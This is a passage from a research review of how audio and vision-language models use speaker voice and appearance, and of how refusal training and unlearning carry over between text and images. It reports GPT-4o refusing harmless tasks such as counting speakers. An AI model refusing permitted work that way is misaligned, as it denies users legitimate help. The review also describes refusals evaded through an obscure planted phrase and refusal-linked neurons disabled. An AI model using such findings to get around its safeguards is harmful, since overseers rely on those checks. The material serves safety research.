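| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
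| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |

Liu and colleagues argue that the low error rates on matching topics show that the models can detect gender from the voice and that the words override it. But GPT-4o's English results look just like those of a model that ignores the voice and guesses gender from the topic. Such a model would do well when voice and topic agree and fail completely when they conflict.

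Neutral topics are a better test of whether a model can detect the speaker's gender, since they give no hint and guessing would be wrong half the time. Gemini was wrong only 3% of the time, so it could detect the gender, and the topic did override it. GLM-4-Voice was close to chance. GPT-4o was wrong 29% of the time, so it got some information from the voice but much less reliably than Gemini. Kimi-Audio gave the clearest null result, following the voice every time in English and Spanish even when the topic pointed the other way.

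These results make it plausible that GPT-4o scored low on the term choices because it processes voices poorly. In both experiments, its answers depended much more on the words than on the voice. But the evidence is limited because Liu and colleagues used only one male and one female voice in each language.

### Promotion decisions and refusals in GPT-4o

He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Model Hears You*, tested whether a speaker's voice affects GPT-4o's decisions. (The paper also appears as *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*.) They had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones.

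A real difference here would point to route blocking, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to infer a speaker's gender. But the percentages come from small samples (13 of 20 male voices and 8 of 23 female voices), and by Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. GPT-4o also favoured men for promotion as makeup salespeople (45% against 26%), which suggests a general preference for male voices more than a stereotype about construction. Some other versions of the task showed less bias or none.

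He and colleagues have stronger evidence about identifying speakers. They found instructions that usually got GPT-4o to say who was talking, and tested it on recordings newer than its training data, after removing clips that it could identify from the transcript. Among the clips it answered, it named Donald Trump correctly every time and Kamala Harris 72% of the time, but the poet Ocean Vuong only 12%. OpenAI's training had therefore left much of the model's ability to recognize famous voices in place. But who is speaking is a factual question, and being able to answer it doesn't show that GPT-4o treats speakers differently.

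GPT-4o's refusals are also only a rough guide to which tasks it treats as sensitive. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* that the model declined some harmless tasks, such as counting the speakers in a recording. Its refusal rate for checking whether two clips had the same speaker varied widely between datasets. They suspect that the wording of the instructions or the audio quality caused this variation, and suggest that training the model not to make up answers may lead it to decline when a recording is difficult.

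### Accents that models could not name

A speaker's voice might affect a model's replies even if the model can't report what it detected. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They cloned one male and one female voice for each of six English accents, had the clones ask three audio models for advice, and compared the 2,880 replies.

The models identified the accent correctly in 35 of 180 cases (19.4%). Guessing would give 16.7%, so this result is within the range of chance. In 95% of cases they said the speaker had a mainstream US accent.

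Another language model then judged pairs of replies for helpfulness without knowing who had asked. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest share of any accent. This share is low partly because many comparisons were ties. With ties excluded, these replies won 142 comparisons and lost 192, a win rate of 42.5%, which is still significantly below half (p = 0.007).

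Other tests were less clear. When the judge scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the scores did not differ significantly by accent across the three models combined (p = 0.33). When the judge picked the best and worst of six replies, the results for each accent also did not differ significantly from those for US English. But eighteen human raters, who saw four replies at a time, ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than replies to US English.

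The voices are the main weakness of the study. It used only two speakers per accent, so the models may have reacted to those two people, or to flaws in the voice cloning, as Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge. One model, LFM2-Audio, also transcribed Eastern European speech much less accurately than US speech, so some of its poor advice may have come from mishearing the question. OmniVinci didn't have this transcription problem, yet it produced 568 of the 879 low-scoring replies. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three at naming accents, produced four of them.

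So the result is suggestive at most. If it holds up, a model can give a speaker worse advice even when it fails to name their accent, and refusing to name it wouldn't prevent that either. The models here did not refuse, so the study can't show whether training them to refuse would change the advice.

### Hearing a cue without using it

When a speaker's voice doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have missed the cue or detected it without using it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) introduces BASIS-Bench to distinguish these cases. In one part, eight models hear the start of a statement and choose between a continuation that fits a stereotype about the speaker and one that contradicts it. The paper compares each model's choices from a transcript, from the voice, and from the voice with the speaker's age stated in text. It also tests whether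 the model can recognize the speaker's age.

The table gives results in percent for five of the models. The last three columns show how often each model chose the stereotypical continuation for elderly men; a balanced model would score 50%.

| Model | Elderly voices recognized | Younger voices recognized | Transcript only | Voice | Voice and stated age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1 | 75.0 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 85.3 |
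| MOSS-Audio | 96.3 | 57.6 | 52.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 85.8 | 29.5 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| Voxtral | 13.4 | 85.7 | 43.0 | 48.8 | 75.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.0 | 100 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 54.2 |

Voxtral's choices from the voice alone were nearly balanced, but it could hardly tell old voices from young ones. When given the speaker's age, it chose the stereotype three times out of four. Audio Flamingo 3 couldn't detect age from the voice either, but its choices stayed close to balanced even when it was given the age, so its age stereotypes seem much weaker. Audio Flamingo Next recognized fewer than a third of the younger voices, so its success with elderly ones owed much to its tendency to guess "elderly". Its results therefore don't show that it detects age and ignores it, although they appear to at first.

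Qwen3-Omni is the best example of a model that recognizes a speaker's group from the voice but makes little use of it. It recognized both groups fairly well, but the voice raised its stereotypical choices by only 4 points compared with the transcript. Stating the age raised them by another 32 points.

Qwen3-Omni also struggled to use voices when asked to, so this was not restraint. In another task, the researchers told it to choose the answer that suited the speaker's gender, such as the men's or women's version of a product. It chose correctly for 81.6% of women and 40.1% of men, although it could identify gender from the voice about 93% of the time. When the text stated the gender, it chose correctly at least 97% of the time for both.

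Qwen3-Omni responded weakly to a voice and strongly to the same information in words, as GPT-4o did in the experiment with occupations, even though Qwen3-Omni answered direct questions about age and gender. Refusal training is therefore not needed to explain GPT-4o's pattern, although it may have contributed.

### The same model on different tasks

Whether a speaker's voice affects a model's answers also depends heavily on the task. In Choi, Oh and colleagues' (2025) *VoiceBBQ*, models heard short accounts of other people, each read by 16 synthetic voices, and answered questions about them. Changing the reader's gender or accent did not significantly affect Qwen2-Audio's answers, but it did affect LLaMA-Omni's, especially on questions about gender and social class. Holtermann and colleagues, by contrast, found clear bias in Qwen2-Audio and none in LLaMA-Omni.

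Differences between the studies explain part of the conflict. Holtermann and colleagues tested a later version of Llama-Omni and asked it about the speaker. In VoiceBBQ the speaker only narrates the story, so little in the task would prompt even a model with strong stereotypes about women's jobs to apply them to the speaker.

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) measured how much the task matters by giving 12 models five open-ended tasks with recordings of real people. They extracted details such as occupations and hobbies from the replies and compared them across groups of speakers. Their gender score is the total variation distance between the replies to men and to women, on a scale from 0 to 100.

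Qwen2-Audio scored 38 when writing a story for the speaker and 3.8 when assessing the speaker as a job candidate. A version of Gemini scored 20 when suggesting hobbies and 1.2 on the job assessment. The highest score was 46, for hobby suggestions from a model called DeSTA. That score is a distance of 0.46, which leaves 54% overlap, though Lin and colleagues describe replies at that level as barely overlapping. The hobby prompt also included an instruction to use the "implicit context from the audio", which encourages models to take the voice into account.

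On the job assessment, seven of the 12 models showed no significant effect of gender. Eleven showed no significant effect of accent in the main set of recordings, and four of those scored exactly zero. Lin and colleagues caution that most models gave nearly everyone the same verdict of middling competence and average pay. Such uniform ratings don't show whether a model would favour some speakers if it had to choose. The promotion test by He and colleagues required a yes or no for each speaker, which may have given GPT-4o's answers more room to differ.

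## Refusals trained in text and tested in images

Most of the experiments so far tested finished models, whose training outsiders couldn't see. Researchers can learn more about what training changes by doing it themselves. In several studies they have trained a model in one modality and tested it in another, usually with a record of its earlier behavior. The training covered facts, names and unwanted content. None of these studies taught a model to decline questions about people's appearance and then checked how it treated those people, so their evidence about judgments is indirect.

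### Drawing something without being able to describe it

In people, aphasia is the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) borrowed the word for models that can draw something from memory but can't describe it. They had ChatGPT-5 reproduce nine famous film posters as images and, in separate conversations, describe the same posters in words. Another model wrote a list of requirements for each poster, such as that Harry Potter is holding the Sword of Gryffindor, and graded both versions. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the images about 6%. One description gave Harry a wand instead of the sword and included four characters who aren't on the poster.

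The gap is large, but the scoring exaggerates it somewhat. When the grader found an invented character in either version, the list gained a requirement that the character be absent. Nearly all the invented characters were in the descriptions. In the one grading run the paper reports in full, these entries account for 20 of the descriptions' 63 errors. Without them, the error rates are 35% for descriptions and 5% for images. The result also comes from only one product, ChatGPT. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok could not reproduce the posters well enough to test, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether one network produces both ChatGPT's text and its images.

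Aerni and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two smaller models with downloadable weights, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which can both read and draw pictures. They trained each model to draw 600 invented people from their names, each with a different combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. The training changed only the backbone, which also writes the model's text, so everything the model learned had to be stored there. The models drew the features about three times as accurately as they could state them. On multiple-choice questions about the same people, they scored close to the 20% expected from guessing.

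In a second experiment, the models learned made-up words for colours, shapes, patterns and positions. They could draw combinations they had never seen, so they had not just memorized pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place about 97% of the time, but it scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked what the position words meant.

Nobody had trained these models to refuse the questions. Their text answers looked like those of a model with no knowledge of the faces, even though that knowledge determined what they drew. Chance-level answers in another modality therefore don't establish that the knowledge has been removed. The finding also complicates the contrast between the image models' refusal to say who was gay and their willingness to draw "gay" faces. If those models resemble Janus-Pro, getting past the refusal might produce only guesses, even if the stereotype could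 still shape what they draw.

*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in three other models. The researchers taught each model 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional player's jersey, through pictures alone.

| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts answered correctly in text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
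| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly and answered none of the questions about them. Li and colleagues describe the overall result as partial transfer from images to text, but only SenseNova-U1 beat the 16% that guessing would have scored. Most of its margin came from questions about which of two countries on a map was larger.

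Their later experiments are better evidence that the knowledge was present but hard to reach. For half of the invented entities, they gave the models worked examples of drawing a picture, reading it and then answering. This improved text answers about the other half. GLM-Omni's accuracy on shapes was 64%, compared with 12% after training on written questions and answers alone. Letting GLM-Omni draw before answering raised its average across all categories from 27% to 41%.

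The gap may also shrink as models improve. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that the gap was widest in models of moderate ability and narrower in the strongest ones tested, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The weakest models also had small gaps, but only because they failed in both modalities.

### Training Janus-Pro to decline

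Aerni and colleagues then asked what this means for safety training. They imagined a developer who wants to stop a model from drawing a certain thing, and chose feet as a harmless stand-in. They first taught Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to an obscure phrase that hardly appears on the web. Then, using only text, they trained it to decline 110 requests for pictures of feet and to accept 110 harmless requests.

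The trained models declined 89% of requests that named feet and none of the harmless ones. When a request used the obscure phrase, they declined only 24% of the time. The researchers also tested drawing ability separately from refusal and found that the models could still draw feet as well as before training.

The refusal clearly left the underlying ability in place here. This is expected, since the training objective covered the decision to accept or decline and not the picture itself. Training could still have damaged the model's ability to draw through side effects on the shared weights, but it did not.

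The 24% figure is much less certain. It averages three training runs, two of which never declined the obscure phrase. The third must therefore have declined it about 70% of the time, so the same procedure can produce a model that usually declines the phrase or one that never does. Aerni and colleagues also planted the phrase themselves. A real developer's model might contain many such expressions or very few, and the experiment can't show which.

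The drop from 89% to 24% also doesn't isolate the effect of modality, because both requests were text prompts for a picture and differed only in wording. Modality is still relevant because Janus-Pro had learned the phrase from pictures, which may have left it unconnected to the word "feet" in text. But a text-only model might also fail to extend a refusal to an obscure synonym. Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching the model the phrase through written definitions and repeating the refusal training. If the refusal then covered the phrase, the original failure would look like a problem of modality.

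### Safety tuning when the words give the danger away

In other experiments, safety training in text carried over to images very well. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2024 that text-only training protected vision-language models better than training on images and text together. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this surprising result in *VLSBench*.

The first experiment reproduced the basic pattern, in which refusals trained in text carry over to requests with images. The original LLaVA 1.5 7B gave safe replies to 51% of the image-and-text requests in one benchmark and 25% in another. After fine-tuning on written refusals alone, it gave safe replies to 96% and nearly 100%. Fine-tuning on pictures and text together gave 99% and 96%, so neither method was clearly better.

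Hu and colleagues then checked whether the models needed the pictures. They had a safety classifier judge each request with and without its picture. In one benchmark, the classifier judged 91.4% of the requests harmful with the picture, and 91.1% harmful both with and without it. Three other benchmarks had similarly small differences. The written questions described the danger in the picture, so a model could refuse correctly by reacting to the words alone.

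VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs, is designed to remove this shortcut. In each pair, the text is harmless and the danger comes from the picture. One pair combines a photograph of drugs and syringes with an innocent-sounding question about getting fast results from the equipment. On these pairs, text-only tuning did worse than tuning with pictures, although neither made the models reliably safe.

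They found that applying Chakraborty and colleagues' method to LLaVA 1.5 7B produced safe replies in 95% to 100% of cases on the older benchmarks. It also reduced the model's scores on two tests of general ability to zero, because the model had started repeating itself. A model that can't say anything useful will appear safe, so a high safety score alone is little evidence of what it has learned to avoid.

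Whether the danger is in the words or the picture also matters for questions about people. "Is this person gay?" is recognisably sensitive without the photograph, so a refusal learned from text should often cover it. The wording of a request to shortlist applicants isn't recognisably sensitive, even if their photographs show their race or sex. Text-only training is therefore likely to work best on direct questions and worst on indirect tasks in which a judgment could do harm.

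In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern across ten languages. Models were more vulnerable in languages with less training data when the danger was in the text, but in the languages with the most when it was in the picture. Perhaps safety training in major languages teaches models to react to dangerous words, which doesn't help when the words are harmless. But the study trained no models, and the ones it tested may have understood the pictures and questions better in major languages, which would make their harmful answers more competent.

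### Unlearning harmful answers

Refusal training rewards a model for declining. Machine unlearning goes further by trying to remove particular knowledge or behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used a method that combines the two. It minimizes

−0.5 L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(original model ‖ new model).

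Here L is the usual fine-tuning loss. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs close to the original. Plain refusal training has only the second term.

After unlearning in text, three older vision-language models, LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, each gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests presented as images. After unlearning with images, a safety classifier still flagged 13.9% of LLaVA's answers to text requests, 9.7% of IDEFICS's and 2.8% of InstructBLIP's. Those figures are probably too low, because human raters found that the classifier missed about half of the unsafe answers.

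Refusals trained in text therefore seem to transfer to images better than refusals trained in images transfer to text, but the two tests are not comparable. The images in the first test were pictures of written requests, so a model that can read them receives nearly the same words as in its text training. The result doesn't show that the refusal would extend to a photograph of what the words describe. Even for written requests, the effect weakened when Balaji and colleagues changed how the images presented the text, and the classifier flagged 16% to 39% of the answers. They conclude that unlearning had changed the models' tendency to refuse without erasing the models' knowledge.

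A measurement inside LLaVA supports this conclusion. After text unlearning, the model stopped answering nearly all the harmful requests presented as images. Yet its internal activations for harmful images had a similarity of 0.95 to the original model's, on a scale where 1 means no change. This suggests that the model processed the images much as before and differed mainly in the final steps. It doesn't prove that the knowledge survived, because a high overall similarity could hide the loss of a few important details.

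### Removing facts about people and places

Facts provide a cleaner test than harmful requests, which often contain recognisable words, because a question can identify the same person by name or by photograph. Several benchmarks use this approach. According to *CUSE* (2026), MLLMU-Bench tests unlearning of private information in multimodal models, and CLEAR tests whether facts about a character disappear consistently from text and images. Balaji and colleagues note that results from the two seem to conflict on the value of using images. In MLLMU-Bench, unlearning algorithms designed for text often did better than basic multimodal ones on writing tasks. In CLEAR, unlearning with both text and images worked better than unlearning with either alone. Both results can be true, because the first compares algorithms and the second compares training data.

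Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, attribute much of the difficulty to the way models spread knowledge across representations that several modalities share. If a fact were stored in one shared place, though, removing it through text should also remove it for images. The most direct test of this is UNLINK-VL, a benchmark that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*

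UNLINK-VL covers 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the tested models could recognise by both name and picture. One question asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the matching version shows her photograph and asks where the person in the image was born. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 8B to answer such questions with "I don't know" or something similar, using either text alone or text with images. They then measured how often it still gave the right answer, both to these questions and to questions about related subjects that it was supposed to keep answering.

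| Training | Test | Target facts, before → after | Other facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% → 52.9% | 82.3% → 70.1% |
| Text | Images | 82.6% → 72.6% | 80.8% → 71.7% |
| Images | Images | 82.6% → 48.8% | 80.8% → 69.9% |
| Images | Text | 85.1% → 64.3% | 82.3% → 72.4% |

Text-only training lowered accuracy on the target facts by 32 points in text but only 10 with images. Accuracy on the other facts also fell by 9 points with images, so almost all of the 10-point drop came from the model getting worse at answering questions about pictures in general. Training with images carried over better to text, where accuracy on the targets fell by 21 points, about twice as much as on the other facts.

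Liu and colleagues also tried three unlearning methods that don't train refusals. When all the model's weights were adjusted, text-only training with these methods again reduced accuracy in the image test at least as much on the other facts as on the targets. Refusal training that adjusted far fewer weights was slightly better at singling out the targets. Accuracy with images fell by 5.8 points on the targets and 3.2 on the other facts.

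This experiment is the strongest evidence that a refusal trained in text can fail when the same question is asked with an image. Unlike the Janus-Pro experiment, it changes only how the question identifies its subject and doesn't depend on a planted phrase. Its main weakness is that the training was not very effective even in text, where the model answered more than half of the target questions correctly. OpenAI, by contrast, reported refusal rates near 100% for GPT-4V. More thorough training might carry over better to images.

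Replacing a fact gives a similar result. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited models' weights so that they would complete sentences with a new fact, for example that apples are blue, then requested pictures using prompts that didn't mention the new fact. In the best case for images, 76% of the edits worked in text but only 18.5% appeared in the pictures. The text test was easier because it checked only the first piece of the answer. Still, having the model write out the relevant facts before drawing raised the image success rate by up to 18.6 percentage points, so some of the edits had worked without affecting the pictures.

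### Where the model learned the fact

Whether text training reaches images may also depend on how the model learned the fact. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* by creating 100 fictional people, each with photographs and written descriptions. They trained Gemma 3 4B to name each person from either the photographs or the descriptions, then tested it on new examples of both.

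Models that learned from descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions but only about 35% of people from photographs. Those that learned from photographs named everyone correctly from new photographs and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. Guessing among 100 names would give 1%, so a good deal of knowledge transferred in both directions. Larger versions of Gemma learned more in each modality, but the proportion that transferred hardly changed. Adding captioned pictures of other fictional people helped, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not.

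Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could combine two facts. One model learned to name people from descriptions and to give a named person's favourite number. It did both almost perfectly, but when it had to go straight from a description to the number, it succeeded only 11% of the time. A model that had learned the names from photographs succeeded 65% of the time when it had to go straight from a photograph to the number. Judging a pictured person can require a similar combination, such as connecting the perception that the person is a woman with a separately learned association between women and certain jobs. A model might have both and still not connect them, even when it doesn't refuse.

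Information can also influence a model's output when direct questioning seems unable to extract it. In another experiment, a model was trained only to name the people in photographs, each of which had the person's favourite number printed on it. Direct questions almost never extracted the number afterwards. Yet the model gave the correct name a higher probability when the photograph carried that person's number than when it carried someone else's. This difference distinguished the two cases with an AUC of about 0.70.

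Finally, Wen and colleagues tried to overwrite the names by training the models on different ones. When they used the modality in which a model had learned the names, its accuracy on the old names fell by similar proportions in both modalities. When they used the other modality, the drop was uneven. If a model had learned people from photographs, retraining it on descriptions mostly affected its answers to descriptions, and it could still name most of the people it had known from photographs.

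A name is much simpler than a stereotype, and replacing an answer is different from training a refusal. But the result suggests that text-only training will be less effective at changing judgments that a model learned from pictures. A stereotype about how people look could come from written descriptions, captioned photographs or both, so the same refusal training might weaken it in one model and barely affect it in another.

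## Whether text and images share one refusal mechanism

In the training experiments, refusals trained in text sometimes carried over to images and sometimes barely did, even though the backbone of a vision-language model processes words and pictures with the same weights. Several groups have looked inside the network for an explanation. If text and images share one refusal mechanism, training it through one modality should affect the other, but if each has its own, even thorough training in text could leave refusals of image requests unchanged.

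Nearly all of this work concerns harmful requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, and not questions about people.

### Crossing questions with pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, first tested how models behave. They gave ten models 472 harmful requests, each in 24 versions that combined three kinds of question with eight image conditions. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral one asking for the steps of whatever activity the picture showed. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written as text in an image, in three styles.

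The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model counted as refusals.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful image | Harmless question, harmless image | Harmless question, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful image | Neutral question, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
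| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 98.5 | 97.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
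| GLM-4.1V 9B, reasoning | 79.2 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text. Adding a harmful picture to a harmful question made little difference in most models. When the question was harmless and the picture harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Those refusals mostly had little to do with harm, because harmful pictures raised the refusal rate by only about 4 percentage points on average compared with a harmless photograph.

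But the harmless questions had nothing to do with the pictures, so answering them was the right thing to do. The neutral question is a fairer test, since only the picture can make it dangerous, and there the models refused 65% of the time on average. That is well below the 88% they reached when the picture contained the request in writing, but it is hardly a failure to react to images. (The paper's tables leave out the neutral question with a harmless picture, so some of the 65% may be refusals that any picture would have drawn.)

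The choice of requests also favours text. Li and colleagues started with 992 requests and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused when the request was written, which removed more than half. This guaranteed high refusal rates for the written versions and left little room for a picture to raise them. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to requests of this kind.

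### Finding the neurons

Li and colleagues then looked for "safety neurons" in each model's backbone. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes, and a safety neuron is one whose activity helps cause refusals.

They first compared neuron activity on harmful requests that the model refused with activity on safe requests that it answered, which reduced roughly a million neurons to about two thousand candidates. Every refused request was also about something harmful, so a neuron that responds to the topic of weapons would pass this step as easily as one that contributes to refusing. To distinguish the two, the researchers altered the candidates' activity and measured how much the model's probability of starting a refusal changed, compared with 300 control neurons. They ran the whole search three times because some neurons take over only when others are disabled. The first round found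 between 38% and 78% of the final set.

Using written requests, they found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model (88 on average), less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling these neurons together reduced refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5 9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL 2B, so the neurons account for most refusals in some models but few in others. With them disabled, Qwen3.5 9B usually still declined but used far fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

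The same search with pictures and the neutral question found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. These neurons affected refusals for pictures from the collection used to find them, but had no consistent effect on refusals for new pictures. Four-fifths of the harmful pictures came from one dataset, so the search may have picked up features of that dataset.

One result in the paper supports a shared refusal mechanism more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers found the text neurons without using any images, yet disabling them also reduced refusals when the question was neutral and only the picture was harmful. Refusals fell by an average of 20 points, with drops in nine of the ten models. These neurons evidently serve some of the same function for pictures as for written requests.

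### Five directions against fifty

Refusal might also depend on patterns spread across many neurons. A *direction* is one such pattern, a particular mix of neurons in one layer whose activations rise and fall together. Li and colleagues looked for the directions that best separated harmful inputs from safe ones, and measured how many of them refusals depended on. The effect levelled off at about 5 directions for text but kept growing up to at least 50 for images. They conclude that safety is concentrated in a few directions for text and spread across many for images.

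The figures for Qwen2.5-VL, the only model with a reported comparison to random directions, don't support this contrast very well. The effect on text levelled off at 5 to 7 points, in a model that refuses about 90% of harmful written requests, so these directions capture very little of its text safety. For images, interfering with one direction lowered refusals by 30 points, against 5 for a random direction. With 50 directions, the drops were 53 and 25 points. The effect beyond that of random directions was thus 25 points with one direction and 28 with 50, so visual safety in this model looks rather concentrated.

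In three other models, the image effect grew a lot between 5 and 50 directions. In Qwen3-VL 2B, for example, it rose from 7 points to 42. Without random comparisons, it is hard to know how much of that growth is real. The neuron counts are better evidence that text and images differ.

### What a blank image does

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that refusal depends mainly on text. They attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. None of the requests mentioned an image. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

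They measured each model's refusal threshold with a formula from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The measure c equals −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower c means more refusals overall. Without an image, Qwen3-VL 2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones, so c = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With a blank image, it refused 96.8% of harmful requests and 74.1% of harmless ones, and c fell to −1.25.

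The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. One version of LLaVA went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to refusing 29.3%. Wherever refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, they moved in the same direction. An everyday photograph had almost the same effect as the blank image, while filler text of the same length usually did not.

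The two studies conflict less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They found that the presence of an image mattered but its content hardly did, which is close to what Li and colleagues found with harmful questions. The blank image could also affect refusals more in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because many of the requests were borderline.

Their results also point to a shared final step. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not change how the model processed the words, but refusals still shifted. In three of five models, an internal signal that predicts refusal of written requests shifted with the image before the model began its reply. The signal did not shift in the other two models, although their refusals also changed.

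This effect complicates other comparisons between text and images. In CSR-Bench, the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL 8B declined to judge people about equally often in text, but with a picture the reasoning version declined much less often. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image to harmless requests raised the ordinary version's refusal rate from 50.3% to 77.6% and lowered the reasoning version's from 50.8% to 27.8%. Some of the difference in CSR-Bench may therefore come from the presence of an image rather than from the people in it.

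### The refusal direction

A more direct test of sharing is to compute a refusal direction from text and see whether it works on images. Arditi and colleagues popularized the method for language models in 2024. At a given layer, the direction is a difference in means,

d = μ_ref − μ_acc,

where μ_ref is the model's average activation on requests it refuses and μ_acc is its average on requests it answers. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as being English questions. What remains includes the tendency to refuse, along with anything else that differs between the groups. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector d̂, and the product h · d̂ measures how far a new activation h points towards refusal. Researchers can also add some of d̂ to an activation and see whether the model refuses more.

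In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) computed a refusal direction, d, from written requests alone and asked three models to caption safe and unsafe pictures. They strengthened the part of each activation that already lay along d. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so a direction learned only from text carried some information about the danger in a picture.

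It also caused many refusals of harmless pictures. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused to caption 96.4% of the harmless pictures. This happened because adding any picture shifts the activations partly along the refusal direction.

Suppose, for example, that activations along the refusal direction average 1 for answered text requests and 5 for refused ones, so the midpoint is 3. Suppose also that including a picture adds 4. A harmless photograph that would otherwise score 1 then scores 5, the same as the average refused text request, and a dangerous one that would otherwise score 4 scores 8. Both are above the midpoint, so both look like requests to refuse. Subtracting 4 from each puts them back on opposite sides of the midpoint.

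The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), estimates this shift by showing the model plain, randomly coloured images, which have no content to be safe or unsafe. It subtracts their average activation, μ_neu, and uses

s = max(0, (h − μ_neu) · d̂) d̂

to decide what to strengthen. If the re-centred activation points away from refusal, s is zero and the model proceeds as usual. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model refused to caption.

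| Model | Unsafe pictures, before → after MARS | Safe pictures, before → after MARS | Safe pictures, without re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | – |

The gap in refusals between safe and unsafe pictures matters because a strong enough push towards refusal would make a model decline anything. MARS uses no examples of unsafe pictures, so the gap must come from how the model already represents them. Before the intervention, Molmo2 captioned nearly every unsafe picture, yet its activations distinguished them from safe ones along a direction computed from text.

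The method has more side effects in some models than in others. Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of general knowledge with images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, so it was probably declining or mishandling ordinary questions as well. D'Incà and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. On a separate set of attacks, Qwen3-VL initially refused only 62% by that measure, but a safety classifier judged 92% of its replies safe.

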